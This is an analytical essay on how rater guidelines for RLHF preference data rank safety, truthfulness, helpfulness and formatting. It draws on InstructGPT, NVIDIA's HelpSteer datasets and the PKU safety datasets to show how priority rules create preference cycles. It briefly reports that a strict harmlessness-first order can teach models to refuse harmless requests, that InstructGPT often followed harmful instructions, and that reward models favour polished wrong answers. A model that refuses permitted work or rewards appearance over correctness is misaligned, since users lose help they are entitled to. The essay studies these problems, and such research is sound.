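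Separate grades are also hard to compare between raters. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that when people rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, each rater's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. When people compared items in pairs instead, their rankings were closer to the consensus. If a lenient rater grades one sunburn answer and a strict rater grades another, the gap between the grades may reflect the raters more than the answers. The same rater should therefore grade all the answers to a prompt, or the developers should average several raters' grades for each answer.

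Grading many answers takes fewer readings than comparing them in pairs. Nine answers make 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. The annotators for *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, took about three minutes per comparison, so 36 would take almost two hours. A grader needs to read each answer carefully only once, but has to apply a definition of every grade. Hwang, Naik and colleagues note in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) that comparisons spare raters from applying precise definitions, but they also found that researchers need separate judgments of each attribute to measure it reliably. For long answers, reading may take most of the time with either method. The experts in that study needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three research reports.

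### What counts as a misjudged comparison

We need a standard for the right verdict before we can say that a rule misjudges a near-tie. Suppose the standard is an overall judgment in which one point of safety is worth ten points of helpfulness. The brief answer then scores 41 + 1 = 42, the medium answer 40 + 3 = 43 and the full answer 39 + 5 = 44, so the more helpful answer should win every comparison. If the safety values are instead 4.7, 4.0 and 3.3, the totals are 48, 43 and 38, and the safer answer should win every comparison.

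The table shows how the three versions do by this standard. The percentages for misjudged comparisons are averages over the three pairs.

| | Strict comparison | Tolerance of 1 point | Whole-number grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles, answers 0.1 apart | 23% | 5% | None |
| Cycles, answers 0.7 apart | 1% | 43% | None |
| Misjudged, answers 0.1 apart | 60% | 4% | 20% |
| Misjudged, answers 0.7 apart | 5% | 55% | 24% |
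| Rater effort | One safety comparison per pair | One safety comparison per pair, plus helpfulness when safety is close | One safety grade per answer, plus helpfulness grades where safety grades tie |

The strict version does worse than a coin toss on near-ties because it favours the less helpful answer. It does well when the answers are 0.7 points apart, where the version with a tolerance fails. Grading gets a fifth to a quarter of comparisons wrong in both cases, and is the only version that never produces a cycle. A narrower tolerance or finer grades would change these figures. Finer grades, for example, would get fewer of the wider gaps wrong but would let smaller differences in safety override helpfulness.

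The results also depend on the weights. In every pair of the original sunburn answers, the difference in helpfulness is 20 times the difference in safety, so the safer answer should win only if a point of safety is worth more than 20 points of helpfulness. The weights of 125 for safety and 5 for helpfulness, which reproduce a strict order on five grades, make a point of safety worth 25 points of helpfulness. With those weights, the brief answer should win.

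Someone who believes that any difference in safety should decide would reach the same verdict. By their standard, the strict version gives the wrong result in 40% of comparisons between the original answers, solely because of the rater's errors. The tolerance version misjudges 96% of those comparisons, and the grading version misjudges 80%. The strict version, which was the worst of the three on near-ties under the other standard, is therefore the best under this one.

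*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that hides the true label, and argues that researchers should record disagreement that comes from people's beliefs instead of removing it. Under that definition, misreading a difference of 0.1 is noise. More careful reading would not settle whether that difference should outweigh a much more helpful answer, because that is a disagreement about values.

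Experts can also disagree about what counts as safe. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to grade 360 AI answers about mental health on five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to agree on how to use them. For severity of potential harm, the reliability of a single psychiatrist's grades was 0.19 (below 0.40 counts as poor). In interviews, one psychiatrist said the first question was always whether an answer could hurt someone. Another objected that a safe answer could be so cold or generic that the person closes the chat and never tries again. On the second view, an unhelpful answer can itself be unsafe, so the two psychiatrists could follow the same safety-first rule and still choose different answers.

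## InstructGPT's instructions of 2022: an order with an exception

In 2022, OpenAI gave the contractors who evaluated InstructGPT a priority order with an exception for near-ties. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes an excerpt from the order. The model is long out of date, but the wording is clear enough to show how such an exception affects transitivity.

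The raters had to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer does what the user meant to ask for, clearly and without rambling. A truthful answer contains accurate information and doesn't mislead the user. A harmless answer doesn't hurt people, property, the environment or important institutions. OpenAI used truthfulness instead of honesty because judging honesty would require comparing an answer with what the model believes, which the researchers had no way to find out.

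Labelers had to rate the more truthful and harmless answer above the more helpful one in most cases. They were to rate the more helpful answer higher only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task did not seem to be in a "high stakes domain", such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

The instructions did not rank truthfulness against harmlessness. If two answers were about equally helpful but had different faults, raters had to rank the one more likely to harm the end user lower, or call a tie if the task didn't make this clear. In borderline cases, they were to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, which amounts to an overall judgment.

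### How the exception permits a cycle

Suppose a user asks for a plan for a day trip to a small town. Answer X names two sights and gets everything right. Answer Y plans the whole day but gives one wrong opening time. Answer Z adds restaurants and buses, but several of the times are wrong and one restaurant doesn't exist. All three are equally harmless. A rater grades truthfulness from 1 to 3 and helpfulness from 1 to 5:

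| Answer | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 5 |

OpenAI did not define "slightly less" or "much more", so this example assumes that "slightly less" means one grade less and "much more" means two grades more. Y beats X because it is two grades more helpful and only one grade less truthful. Z beats Y for the same reason. But Z is two grades less truthful than X, so the exception doesn't apply and X beats Z. The rater has followed the instructions in every comparison, but the preferences form a cycle.

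As in Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, two gaps that are each small enough to excuse add up to one that is too large. OpenAI's exception is narrower than Tversky's rule, though, because a small gain in helpfulness is not enough to trigger it. The two scales allow 15 combinations of grades, which make 455 possible sets of three. Only one set, X, Y and Z, forms a cycle. If any gain in helpfulness could make up for one grade of truthfulness, ten sets would. These figures count possible grades, and real answers may cluster in some combinations.

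The result also depends on how many grades "much more" and "slightly less" cover. If "much more" meant three grades, no cycle could form, because two gains of three grades don't fit on a five-point scale. If "slightly less" covered two grades and "much more" still meant two, answers graded (3,1), (2,2) and (1,3) would form a cycle in the opposite direction. Neighbouring answers differ by only one grade in helpfulness, which is too little to trigger the exception, so the more truthful one wins. The first and last answers differ by two grades, which triggers the exception, so the less truthful one wins.

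The problem doesn't arise in high-stakes tasks, because the exception never applies to them. Whether a task is high-stakes depends on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer being compared. But in these tasks, even a tiny lead on a higher-priority criterion can decide the comparison. A rater would probably count the sunburn question from the previous section as medical advice, so the brief answer would normally win, however small its lead on safety.

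### Why the cycle would not have appeared in the data

OpenAI's raters did not record a separate verdict for each pair. They first gave each answer an overall grade from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content. Then they put all the answers to the prompt in one ranked list. Since a ranked list cannot contain a cycle, a rater who reached all three verdicts would have to give one up:

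| List, best answer first | Verdict the rater gives up |
|---|---|
| Z, Y, X | X beats Z |
| X, Z, Y | Y beats X |
| Y, X, Z | Z beats Y |

The other three possible lists contradict two verdicts each.

The instructions don't tell the rater which verdict to give up, so the choice may depend on the order in which they compare the answers. Suppose a rater starts with X, puts Y above it, and then compares Z with Y. Z wins and takes first place, and the rater may never compare it with X. If the rater instead compares Z with X first, Z loses and comes last. Z, the least truthful answer, can therefore finish first or last under the same rule, and neither ranking shows the conflict.

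The training data also came from ranked lists. If a rater had given up a verdict on one pair to rank the list, that pair would have looked like any other comparison once the researchers split the list into pairs. In a list of nine, the order of the eight neighbouring pairs determines the order of the other 28, so the rater may never have compared most of the 36 pairs directly.

The researchers used lists to collect comparisons faster, but the pairs from a list were closely related. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning the training examples too closely to predict new ones well. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, which also saved computation because the model had to process each answer only once.

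A ranked list makes one rater's labels transitive whatever rule the rater follows, but it does not make different raters agree. Suppose three raters rank the trip plans and each gives up a different verdict, producing the three lists in the table. Two lists put Y above X, two put X above Z, and two put Z above Y, so a majority vote brings back the original cycle. OpenAI would rarely have seen this, because to save money it had only one rater label most comparisons.

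The main measure in the final evaluations could also hide a cycle. OpenAI reported how often raters preferred each model's answers to those of a baseline model trained only on answers written by people. If the baseline wrote Y, Z would beat Y and X would lose to it. The model that wrote Z would then look better than the one that wrote X, even though X beats Z under the instructions.

### Ties

OpenAI encouraged raters to record a tie when two answers seemed similar in quality. Ties in a list are transitive too, but a rater whose comparisons of three answers conflict can give all three the same rank. The researchers dropped ties before training the reward model, so a conflict settled this way would not appear in the training data.

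Dropping ties also removes information about real near-ties. If a rater sorts nine answers into three groups of three, nine of the 36 pairs are ties, which leaves 27. The reward model's training data then reflects only indirectly that the rater saw two answers as equal, through how each of them compares with the other answers.

Some later guidelines, including those for HelpSteer2-Preference in the next section, make raters prefer one answer. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) draws partly on OpenAI's guidelines but leaves out the priority order. Raters compare two answers on helpfulness alone, using an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. It defines the more helpful answer as the one the rater personally finds more useful. Because this is an overall judgment and raters see only two answers at a time, their preferences can form cycles.

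### Helpfulness first in training

The rule with the exception applied only to the final evaluations. When raters labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so the same pair of outputs could get opposite labels in training and evaluation.

Suppose a user asks for a loan application that overstates their income. Answer P writes it as requested. Answer Q uses the real income and explains that overstating it is fraud. In training, P ranks higher because it does what the user asked. In the final evaluation, Q ranks higher because promoting illegal activity counts as harm under the instructions, and the exception doesn't cover high-stakes tasks such as loan applications. A reward model trained on pairs like this would score P higher, and the language model would learn to write answers that the evaluators mark down.

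According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because those were what it really cared about. Doing the same in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and the researchers feared it might start refusing innocuous ones too. They also wanted developers to be able to adjust what the model refuses, since some applications are riskier than others. Even toxic text can be useful, for example to train a program that detects it.

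Raters had trouble judging harm as well. Earlier in the project, OpenAI asked them whether each answer was potentially harmful, but this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. OpenAI replaced the question with more specific ones, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group. A priority order is hard to apply if raters cannot judge its top attribute.

The worry about refusals comes partly from near-ties in harmlessness. If a user asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife, a refusal is slightly safer than a good answer, so a strict harmlessness-first order favours the refusal. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to prefer refusals in general. The exception in the evaluation instructions, which also permits cycles, would prevent this because the good answer is much more helpful and only slightly less harmless.

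InstructGPT behaved broadly as one would expect when helpfulness comes first. It usually followed the user's instructions even when this could cause harm, which the researchers called perhaps its greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

However, the model did not become less truthful. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summaries, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. An accurate summary is usually also more helpful, so both orders probably gave the same label to most pairs of answers on these tasks. Requests like the loan application may also have been uncommon, since raters marked only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content.

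### A stricter order for toxicity

OpenAI gave raters a different rule for a test of toxic language. The raters read the start of a sentence, which could be rude or violent, and several continuations of it. The models that wrote the continuations had been told to be respectful, plausible and non-toxic. The raters scored each continuation for toxicity and plausibility, then ranked them. If every continuation was plausible, differences in toxicity took priority. In OpenAI's example, one continuation is a bit more plausible but a bit more toxic than another, and the less toxic one ranks higher.

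This rule makes no exception for small differences, so it cannot produce a cycle like the one between X, Y and Z. But it also means that a very small difference can determine the ranking. The toxicity scale had only three grades, from 0 to 2, so raters could give two continuations the same grade and still have to rank them by which seemed slightly more toxic.

Without the condition about plausibility, a model could rank highly by writing almost nothing. The baseline model wrote the least toxic continuations of all OpenAI's models, but raters found them the least plausible and ranked them lowest. The researchers suggest these continuations may have been very short or garbled. A rule that considered only toxicity would probably have ranked them first.

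The condition applies to the whole list, so if even one continuation is implausible, raters are told to use their best judgment. Adding a garbled third continuation could therefore change how they rank the other two. OpenAI could have prevented this by telling raters to rank every plausible continuation above every implausible one, and then to rank each group by toxicity.

### What OpenAI has published since

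Little is public about the instructions that OpenAI's raters have followed since InstructGPT. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes how reviewers rated possible ChatGPT answers under written guidelines and discussed them with the company every week. OpenAI published only the part on political and controversial topics. Kopytoff's *‘I can’t answer that’* (2023) reports that these guidelines date from July 2022 and that OpenAI updated them in December, after ChatGPT's launch. They allow ChatGPT to give an argument for using more fossil fuels, for example, but not to argue for genocide in its own voice. Rules like these settle a comparison when only one answer breaks them, but if both answers break a rule, the reviewer still has to decide which fault is worse.

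In May 2024, OpenAI released the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the company planned to use it as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who work with human feedback. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported at the time that OpenAI had not yet used it in that form.

The Model Spec has a priority order, but it ranks instructions instead of attributes. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), each instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. A safety rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, while a user's request to be roasted generally overrides the default against abuse. Truthfulness is a default that users can override with an explicit instruction, so it does not always come before doing what the user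 asks. OpenAI also says the Model Spec does not cover all of its training or internal policies, so its raters may have more detailed rules.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. They include harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI calls the last of these the foundation of its approach, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The new version also drops much of the detailed guidance on style.

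Commercial contracts may be one reason developers publish so little about their raters' work. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* notes that complex agreements with data providers often cover the preference data itself.

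## HelpSteer2-Preference: a strict order published in full

In October 2024, the chip maker NVIDIA released a set of comparisons along with the priority order its raters had worked under. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, print the order in an appendix. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT made an exception for small differences, but NVIDIA's do not: "Trade-offs should favor higher priority characteristics." Raters compare two answers on these attributes, from the top:

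1. Instruction following. The answer does everything the prompt asks, and the main request counts for more than the details.
2. Correctness. The answer is accurate and complete, challenges false premises and admits when a question has no definite answer. Raters search the internet if they are unsure.
3. Formatting. The answer uses lists, tables and the like where they suit the content.
4. Clarity. The answer is easy to understand and contains no padding.

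If two answers tie on all four, the shorter one wins. Raters use their own judgment only if the answers are also the same length.

A specific formatting request counts as an instruction, so an answer that omits a requested table fails on the top attribute. This doesn't make preferences intransitive, because all the answers being compared respond to the same prompt.

Instruction following is a bigger problem, because it combines several requests. The guidelines give the example of a prompt that asks for a five-day trip to Portugal with a focus on surfing. Suppose three answers fall short in different ways:

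| Answer | Days planned | Days with surfing | Days outside Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A rater who picks the answer that does better on more of the three requests prefers D to E, E to F, and F to D. Giving the main request extra weight breaks the cycle only if that request outweighs the other two combined. The priority order cannot break a cycle within its first item, but giving each answer a fixed grade for instruction following would prevent the cycle. NVIDIA's raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five attributes before comparing, but instruction following was not one of them, and the published order does not refer to the scores.

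### Safety is missing from the order

NVIDIA removed unsafe prompts and answers before the raters saw them, so the order did not need to rank safety. This filtering avoided the hardest conflicts without settling them, so a team that wants to compare refusals with risky answers cannot use NVIDIA's list unchanged.

Other guidelines do include harmlessness in their order, but rank it last. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample from a company that supplies expert raters to AI developers, has raters rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. In its example, a more accurate but somewhat harmful answer ranks above a less accurate and less harmful one, and the rater mentions the trade-off in a written explanation. The sample is a template for clients, so it is not evidence of what any developer used. OpenAI's contractors also put helpfulness first when they labelled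 InstructGPT's training data.

Mercor's documentation on evaluating models instead recommends a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and separate ratings for truthfulness, instruction following, length and style. The overall preference goes to whichever answer is most useful, accurate or satisfying, with no order of priority among the attributes.

### Three strengths of preference

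NVIDIA's raters also recorded how much better the preferred answer was. "Slightly better" is only for minor differences or matters of taste between answers that don't differ in instruction following or correctness. "Better" is for a clear winner over an answer that is still acceptable. "Much better" is for significant differences, for example when one answer is correct and the other isn't.

The rule for "slightly better" makes the strength of a preference depend on the priority order. If two biographies are identical except that one gets a minor date wrong, the rater has to record at least "better". The wording for "much better" arguably applies too, since only one biography is correct.

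Elsewhere, the strengths and the order do not fit together so well:

| Pair | What the order implies | What the strengths imply |
|---|---|---|
| One answer has a minor error, the other has none | The correct answer wins | "Better" or "much better", however small the error |
| Both answers are correct, but one is far easier to read | The readable answer wins | "Better" and "much better" both fit |
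| One answer gives the requested table with a wrong figure, the other gives correct figures as a list | The table wins | One rule makes the table "much better", another makes the list "much better" |

In the last row, the order still determines which answer is preferred, but a rater who starts from the descriptions of preference strength could reasonably choose the list. Preference strength mostly reflects how large the gap seems, not how important the deciding attribute is, so a large difference in formatting can also lead to a stronger preference than a small difference in correctness, even though correctness ranks higher.

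NVIDIA's published examples don't help with such cases. In the example of "much better", the losing answer breaks an instruction and gets facts wrong, so both top attributes favour the same answer. The examples of "slightly better" and "better" both rest partly on the winner's extra information. Since the guidelines count an incomplete answer as less correct, extra facts could rule out "slightly better". The full guidelines contain more examples, which may be clearer.

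A rater who thinks the wrong date hardly matters can get around the rule by treating the two biographies as equally correct. The rater can then record "slightly better", but has to choose the winner on formatting or clarity. This unofficial tolerance can bring back the cycles that Tversky described.

There are signs that raters did something like this. In 58% of the pairs with a slight preference, the answers' helpfulness scores differed by one point. Formatting or clarity could explain a one-point difference, but correctness and helpfulness scores tend to move together, so some of these pairs probably differed in correctness too.

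The strengths affect what the reward model learns. NVIDIA got its best results with a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that multiplies each pair's loss by the strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

loss = −m × log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

This has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with known winners, the reward model reached 92.7% with this loss and 91.5% without using the strengths. Under this formula, a pair that differs greatly in formatting counts for more than a pair rated "better" in which one answer has a small error.

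### No option for a tie

Raters could reject both answers as invalid, but could not call two acceptable answers equally good. Wang and colleagues wanted raters to commit to a preference and look harder for small differences.

Forcing a choice often produces random verdicts on near-ties. The length rule should prevent this, because raters who see a tie will all pick the shorter answer. Length is also a fixed property of each answer, so this last step is transitive. However, the resulting label doesn't measure quality, and a reward model cannot distinguish it from a real but slight preference.

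Some raters evidently wanted a tie. Each rater had to write a justification, and 7.6% of the justifications did not state which answer was better. In some of these, the rater wrote that the two answers were equal.

The raters chose the second answer more often than the first, in 41.6% of pairs against 36.5%. Slight preferences account for 3.7 points of this 5.1-point gap. Position may have swayed raters when they saw little difference between the answers. But the second answer also got the higher helpfulness score more often, by a similar margin, so the second answers may have come from stronger models.

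### How about 10,000 pairs became 7,118

Three to five raters judged each pair independently. NVIDIA measured their agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because of the weighting, opposite verdicts of "much better" lower the score far more than opposite verdicts of "slightly better".

| Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
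| All verdicts | 0.489 |
| After keeping the three most similar verdicts per pair and dropping pairs where these were far apart | 0.843 |
| After also dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero | 0.878 |

Verdicts ranged from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better). The researchers dropped a pair if its three most similar verdicts spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the pairs. For each remaining pair, they averaged the three verdicts and rounded to a whole number, then dropped the 22% that rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original number.

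With these steps, the researchers discarded every pair on which the three retained raters disagreed about the winner. Raters could not enter zero, so verdicts in opposite directions can lie within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. A mix of three such verdicts averages a third of a point either way, which rounds to zero. The final kappa therefore reflects only how far the raters agreed on the strength of the preference.

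The verdicts the researchers set aside may favor the opposite answer. If five raters enter −3, −2, 1, 1 and 2, the researchers keep the three most similar verdicts, 1, 1 and 2, and record a slight preference for the second answer, even though two of the five raters clearly preferred the first.

Selecting similar verdicts can even make random ones look consistent. Suppose every rater tosses a coin between "slightly better" for one answer and for the other:

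| Number of raters | Chance that the three retained verdicts agree |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 100% |

One of NVIDIA's main findings is that raters had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had equal helpfulness scores. The researchers conclude that comparisons can separate answers that a five-point scale treats as equal. That is plausible, but random choices would produce some of these preferences, because at least three of five raters choosing between two answers will always agree. Raters who all followed the length rule would produce more. The 45.5% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often raters saw a difference in quality.

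The discarded pairs had an average of zero, which can only come from "slightly better" verdicts. The guidelines reserve those verdicts for pairs that tie on instruction following and correctness. Before the researchers dropped the zeros, slight preferences made up another 33% of the pairs. So if raters followed the guidelines, formatting, clarity or length decided more than half of the pairs, and about two in five of those averaged zero. The priority order produced the least agreement in its lower half.

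*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), another study of the same project, suggests why. It covers pairs where the separate helpfulness scores from NVIDIA's raters implied different winners. Length played a part in 44% of the disagreements examined, formatting in 32% and errors in 24%, and a disagreement could have several causes. A priority order can specify when raters should compare formatting, but not whether a list is better than paragraphs. Guideline writers would need to add a separate rule for that or accept that tastes differ.

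Dropping the contested pairs improved the reward model. Its RewardBench score fell from 93.7% to 92.7% when the researchers put the pairs with widely spread ratings back, and to 92.3% when they also used every rater's judgment. But every pair in RewardBench has a designated winner, so the benchmark does not measure how the model handles near-ties.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training their own reward models. A model trained on majority verdicts from the helpfulness scores gave the higher-scored answer an average 75% chance of winning when raters agreed on a winner, and 67% when most of them judged the pair a tie. A model trained on every rater's verdict did little better, with 72% and 63%. Leaving close pairs out of the data removes noise, but it also removes the reward model's only examples of answers that deserve equal scores. Restoring the individual verdicts does not seem to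 be enough to fix this.

### What the raters wrote

The written justifications, which averaged about 100 words, give some idea of whether raters followed the order. For each pair, NVIDIA chose one justification from a rater whose verdict matched the overall result and used a language model to classify which attributes it discussed. Helpfulness came up in 77.5% of these justifications, correctness in 61.4%, coherence or clarity in 30.3%, length in 23.6% and complexity in 8%.

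This broadly matches the order, though the list has no separate entry for instruction following or formatting. It would also fit an overall judgment that weighs correctness heavily. An attribute can also appear in a justification without having decided the comparison. In NVIDIA's own example of a slight preference, the justification mentions that both answers are correct before giving formatting as a reason.

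The counts also depend heavily on the method. NVIDIA's first keyword search found words related to coherence in only 3.5% of the justifications. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) counted again with the same word list and found coherence words in 66.5%. Correctness rose from 12.9% to 67.7%. In the later count, raters cited clarity and formatting about as often as correctness, as one would expect if the lower-ranked attributes decided many pairs.

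Wang and colleagues also looked for influences that the guidelines do not mention. Only 5.9% of the justifications discussed qualities such as friendliness or humour, and 1.4% discussed whether an answer agreed with the user or matched the user's style. They take this as a sign that the guidance kept raters focused on substance. But raters who knew the guidelines might have left out such reasons even when those reasons had influenced them.

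The explanations did not help to train a judge. A model trained to compare two answers and write a justification scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while a model trained to output only the winner scored 90%.

### Why the data cannot show that the order works

Every prompt in the dataset has two answers, and a preference cycle needs at least three. The labels therefore could not contain cycles, even if the raters had ignored the order and chosen at random.

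NVIDIA also did not have raters judge the same pairs without the order, so the agreement figures can't show whether the order helped. A test would need at least three answers per prompt, with raters judging each pair at a different time and some raters working without the order. It would also have to keep the near-ties, because cycles are most likely there.

### HelpSteer3-Preference puts an overall grade first

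NVIDIA changed the order in its next dataset, released in March 2025. The new guidelines rank the attributes as follows:

| | HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Instruction following | Overall helpfulness |
| Second | Correctness | Correctness: instruction following, then accuracy |
| Third | Formatting | Clarity, including formatting |
| Fourth | Clarity | Length, only if all else is equal |
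| Fifth | – | Complexity, only if all else is equal |
| "Slightly better" | No difference in the top two attributes | Helpfulness differs by at most one point |

Raters grade each answer's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5, taking all the other attributes into account, and their preference must be consistent with these grades. In effect, the overall judgment now comes first, and the priority order only separates answers with the same grade. An answer with a small error can beat a flawless one if it is more helpful in other ways.

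This still prevents most cycles, because each answer has its own grade before the comparison. Cycles remain possible among answers with equal grades, because raters compare those directly in pairs.

The new guidelines also warn against counting mistakes, a method that can produce cycles when raters apply it attribute by attribute. In their example, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. Raters should prefer the first answer even though it has more mistakes, because its mistakes matter less.

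Linking the preference strengths to the helpfulness grades removes some of the earlier conflicts. A rater can now record a minor error as a slight difference, and "much better" requires a gap of at least two points, even when the difference is in formatting. The ranges overlap, so a gap of one point can be either "slightly better" or "better". Raters still cannot record a tie, and if two answers seem equal, they should slightly prefer the shorter one.

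The dataset is much larger, with 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 raters. Its weighted kappa is 0.890 overall, 0.894 to 0.897 for general, scientific and coding tasks, and 0.857 for tasks in languages other than English. But NVIDIA again calculated kappa after dropping outlying verdicts and pairs with widely spread verdicts. It doesn't report kappa for the raw verdicts, so it is impossible to tell whether raters agreed more under the new order.

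How strongly raters expressed their preferences may also depend on who trained them. In the three English-language task groups, which Scale AI managed, the most common verdicts were close to "better" in one direction or the other. In the other languages, which Translated managed, averages near zero were the most common. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer verdicts, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between the answers. If the vendors explain the difference, their raters understood "better" differently despite working from nearly the same guidelines.

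### Whether the reward model learns the order

A reward model trained on these labels does not necessarily put correctness above formatting. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with wrong ones that sometimes differ by only one word. The correct answer is longer or more elaborately formatted in the easy version, while the wrong answer is in the hard version. A model that always put correctness first and could spot every error would do equally well on both.

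| Training data | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 91.0% | 64.5% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, English tasks | 92.1% | 71.1% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual tasks | 86.5% | 80.0% |

The model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference does far worse when the wrong answer looks better, even though its raters had a strict rule that correctness comes before formatting. The model may still have learned this rule. If it fails to detect an error, it will treat the two answers as equally correct, and the rule then favors the better formatted one. Either way, the user gets a well-presented wrong answer.

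Length has a similar influence, despite the rule that favours shorter answers. The model trained on the English tasks of HelpSteer3-Preference preferred a concise correct answer to a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long. For the multilingual model, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two sets of raters had almost the same priority order, so the order cannot explain the difference between the models.

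## Separate safety and helpfulness judgments: the PKU datasets and clinicians' comparisons

NVIDIA's raters had to keep the whole priority order in mind and record a single verdict. Raters can instead judge each attribute separately, and developers can combine the judgments later. Researchers at Peking University (PKU) have released several datasets with separate judgments of safety and helpfulness.

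### Two rankings of the same answers

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had about 70 raters judge a small language model's answers to some 17,000 prompts, most meant to provoke harmful answers. The raters first checked each answer, together with its question, against 14 categories of harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Then they ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

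For the helpfulness ranking, raters had to consider only whether an answer accomplishes the task, ignoring safety, law, morality and even correctness. A detailed answer to a criminal's question therefore ranks above a refusal. For the harmlessness ranking, they had to put every answer labelled safe above every answer labelled unsafe. As with InstructGPT's ranked lists, neither ranking can contain a cycle. Keeping the two rankings separate also reveals when safety and helpfulness favour different answers, which a single verdict would hide.

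The harmlessness ranking partly overlaps with helpfulness, though. If two answers are about equally safe, the one with more objective evidence, a more balanced view, less legal risk or clearer wording ranks higher under the guidelines. A refusal that adds advice and facts counts as safer than a bare refusal. Several of these qualities also make an answer more helpful, so helpfulness can decide near-ties on safety.

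In the first weeks, raters gave the safety label and both rankings in a single step, and Ji and colleagues rejected every batch. Splitting the task into two stages raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. In the finished dataset, raters agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 82% of the time, but on only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time in each case. Raters were much more consistent when they labelled one answer at a time, although a two-value label leaves many pairs tied.

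### The same comparisons with separate and combined labels

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of judgment in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. The dataset has 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels, drawn from 44,600 prompts, and 166,800 comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Raters recorded which answer was more helpful, which was safer and which was better overall. They could see GPT-4's suggested safety label and its reasoning while they worked.

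Each unsafe answer also has one of three severity levels. Minor harm is limited and people can deal with it themselves. Moderate harm needs a government or professional agency to step in, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. Of the unsafe answers, 72.5% are moderate, so two picked at random would have the same level about 56% of the time. Answers to the same prompt probably match even more often. The guidelines still require raters to decide which answer in such a pair is safer, unless the two are almost identical.

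The helpfulness judgment has its own priority order, with accuracy first, then how much relevant information the answer gives, then how well it follows instructions. An answer that is correct on the main point but wrong in a supplementary detail counts as incorrect. BeaverTails raters ignored correctness when judging helpfulness, so the helpfulness labels in the two datasets measure different things.

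For the combined preference, raters weighed helpfulness against harmlessness directly instead of merging their two earlier verdicts. The published guidelines do not explain how to weigh the two. An overview diagram lists criteria such as quality, clarity and harmlessness, but gives no order or weights. In the diagram's example, one answer complies with a dangerous request and the other refuses. The compliant answer is more helpful, but the refusal is safer and is preferred overall.

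These overall judgments could form cycles, but the dataset offers few chances to find one. Each prompt has about six answers, which make 15 possible pairs, and raters compared fewer than four of those pairs on average.

### Agreement under each scheme

Ji and colleagues report how often raters agreed with GPT-4 (82%), the quality control team (85%) and the researchers (84%), but they don't give separate figures for helpfulness and safety labels. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) do in *Safe RLHF*, an earlier study by the same group. They also collected a single combined preference on answers that raters had also judged separately for helpfulness and safety.

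| Judgment | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 69.0% |
| Safety | 66.5% |
| Combined preference | 61.7% |

The researchers also inspected 10% of the labels. They approved at least 90% of the separate labels, but less than 80% of the combined ones.

Asking separate questions does not guarantee this improvement. The agreement rates in BeaverTails were 62% and 61%, about the same as the rate for combined preferences here, though the answers were not all the same.

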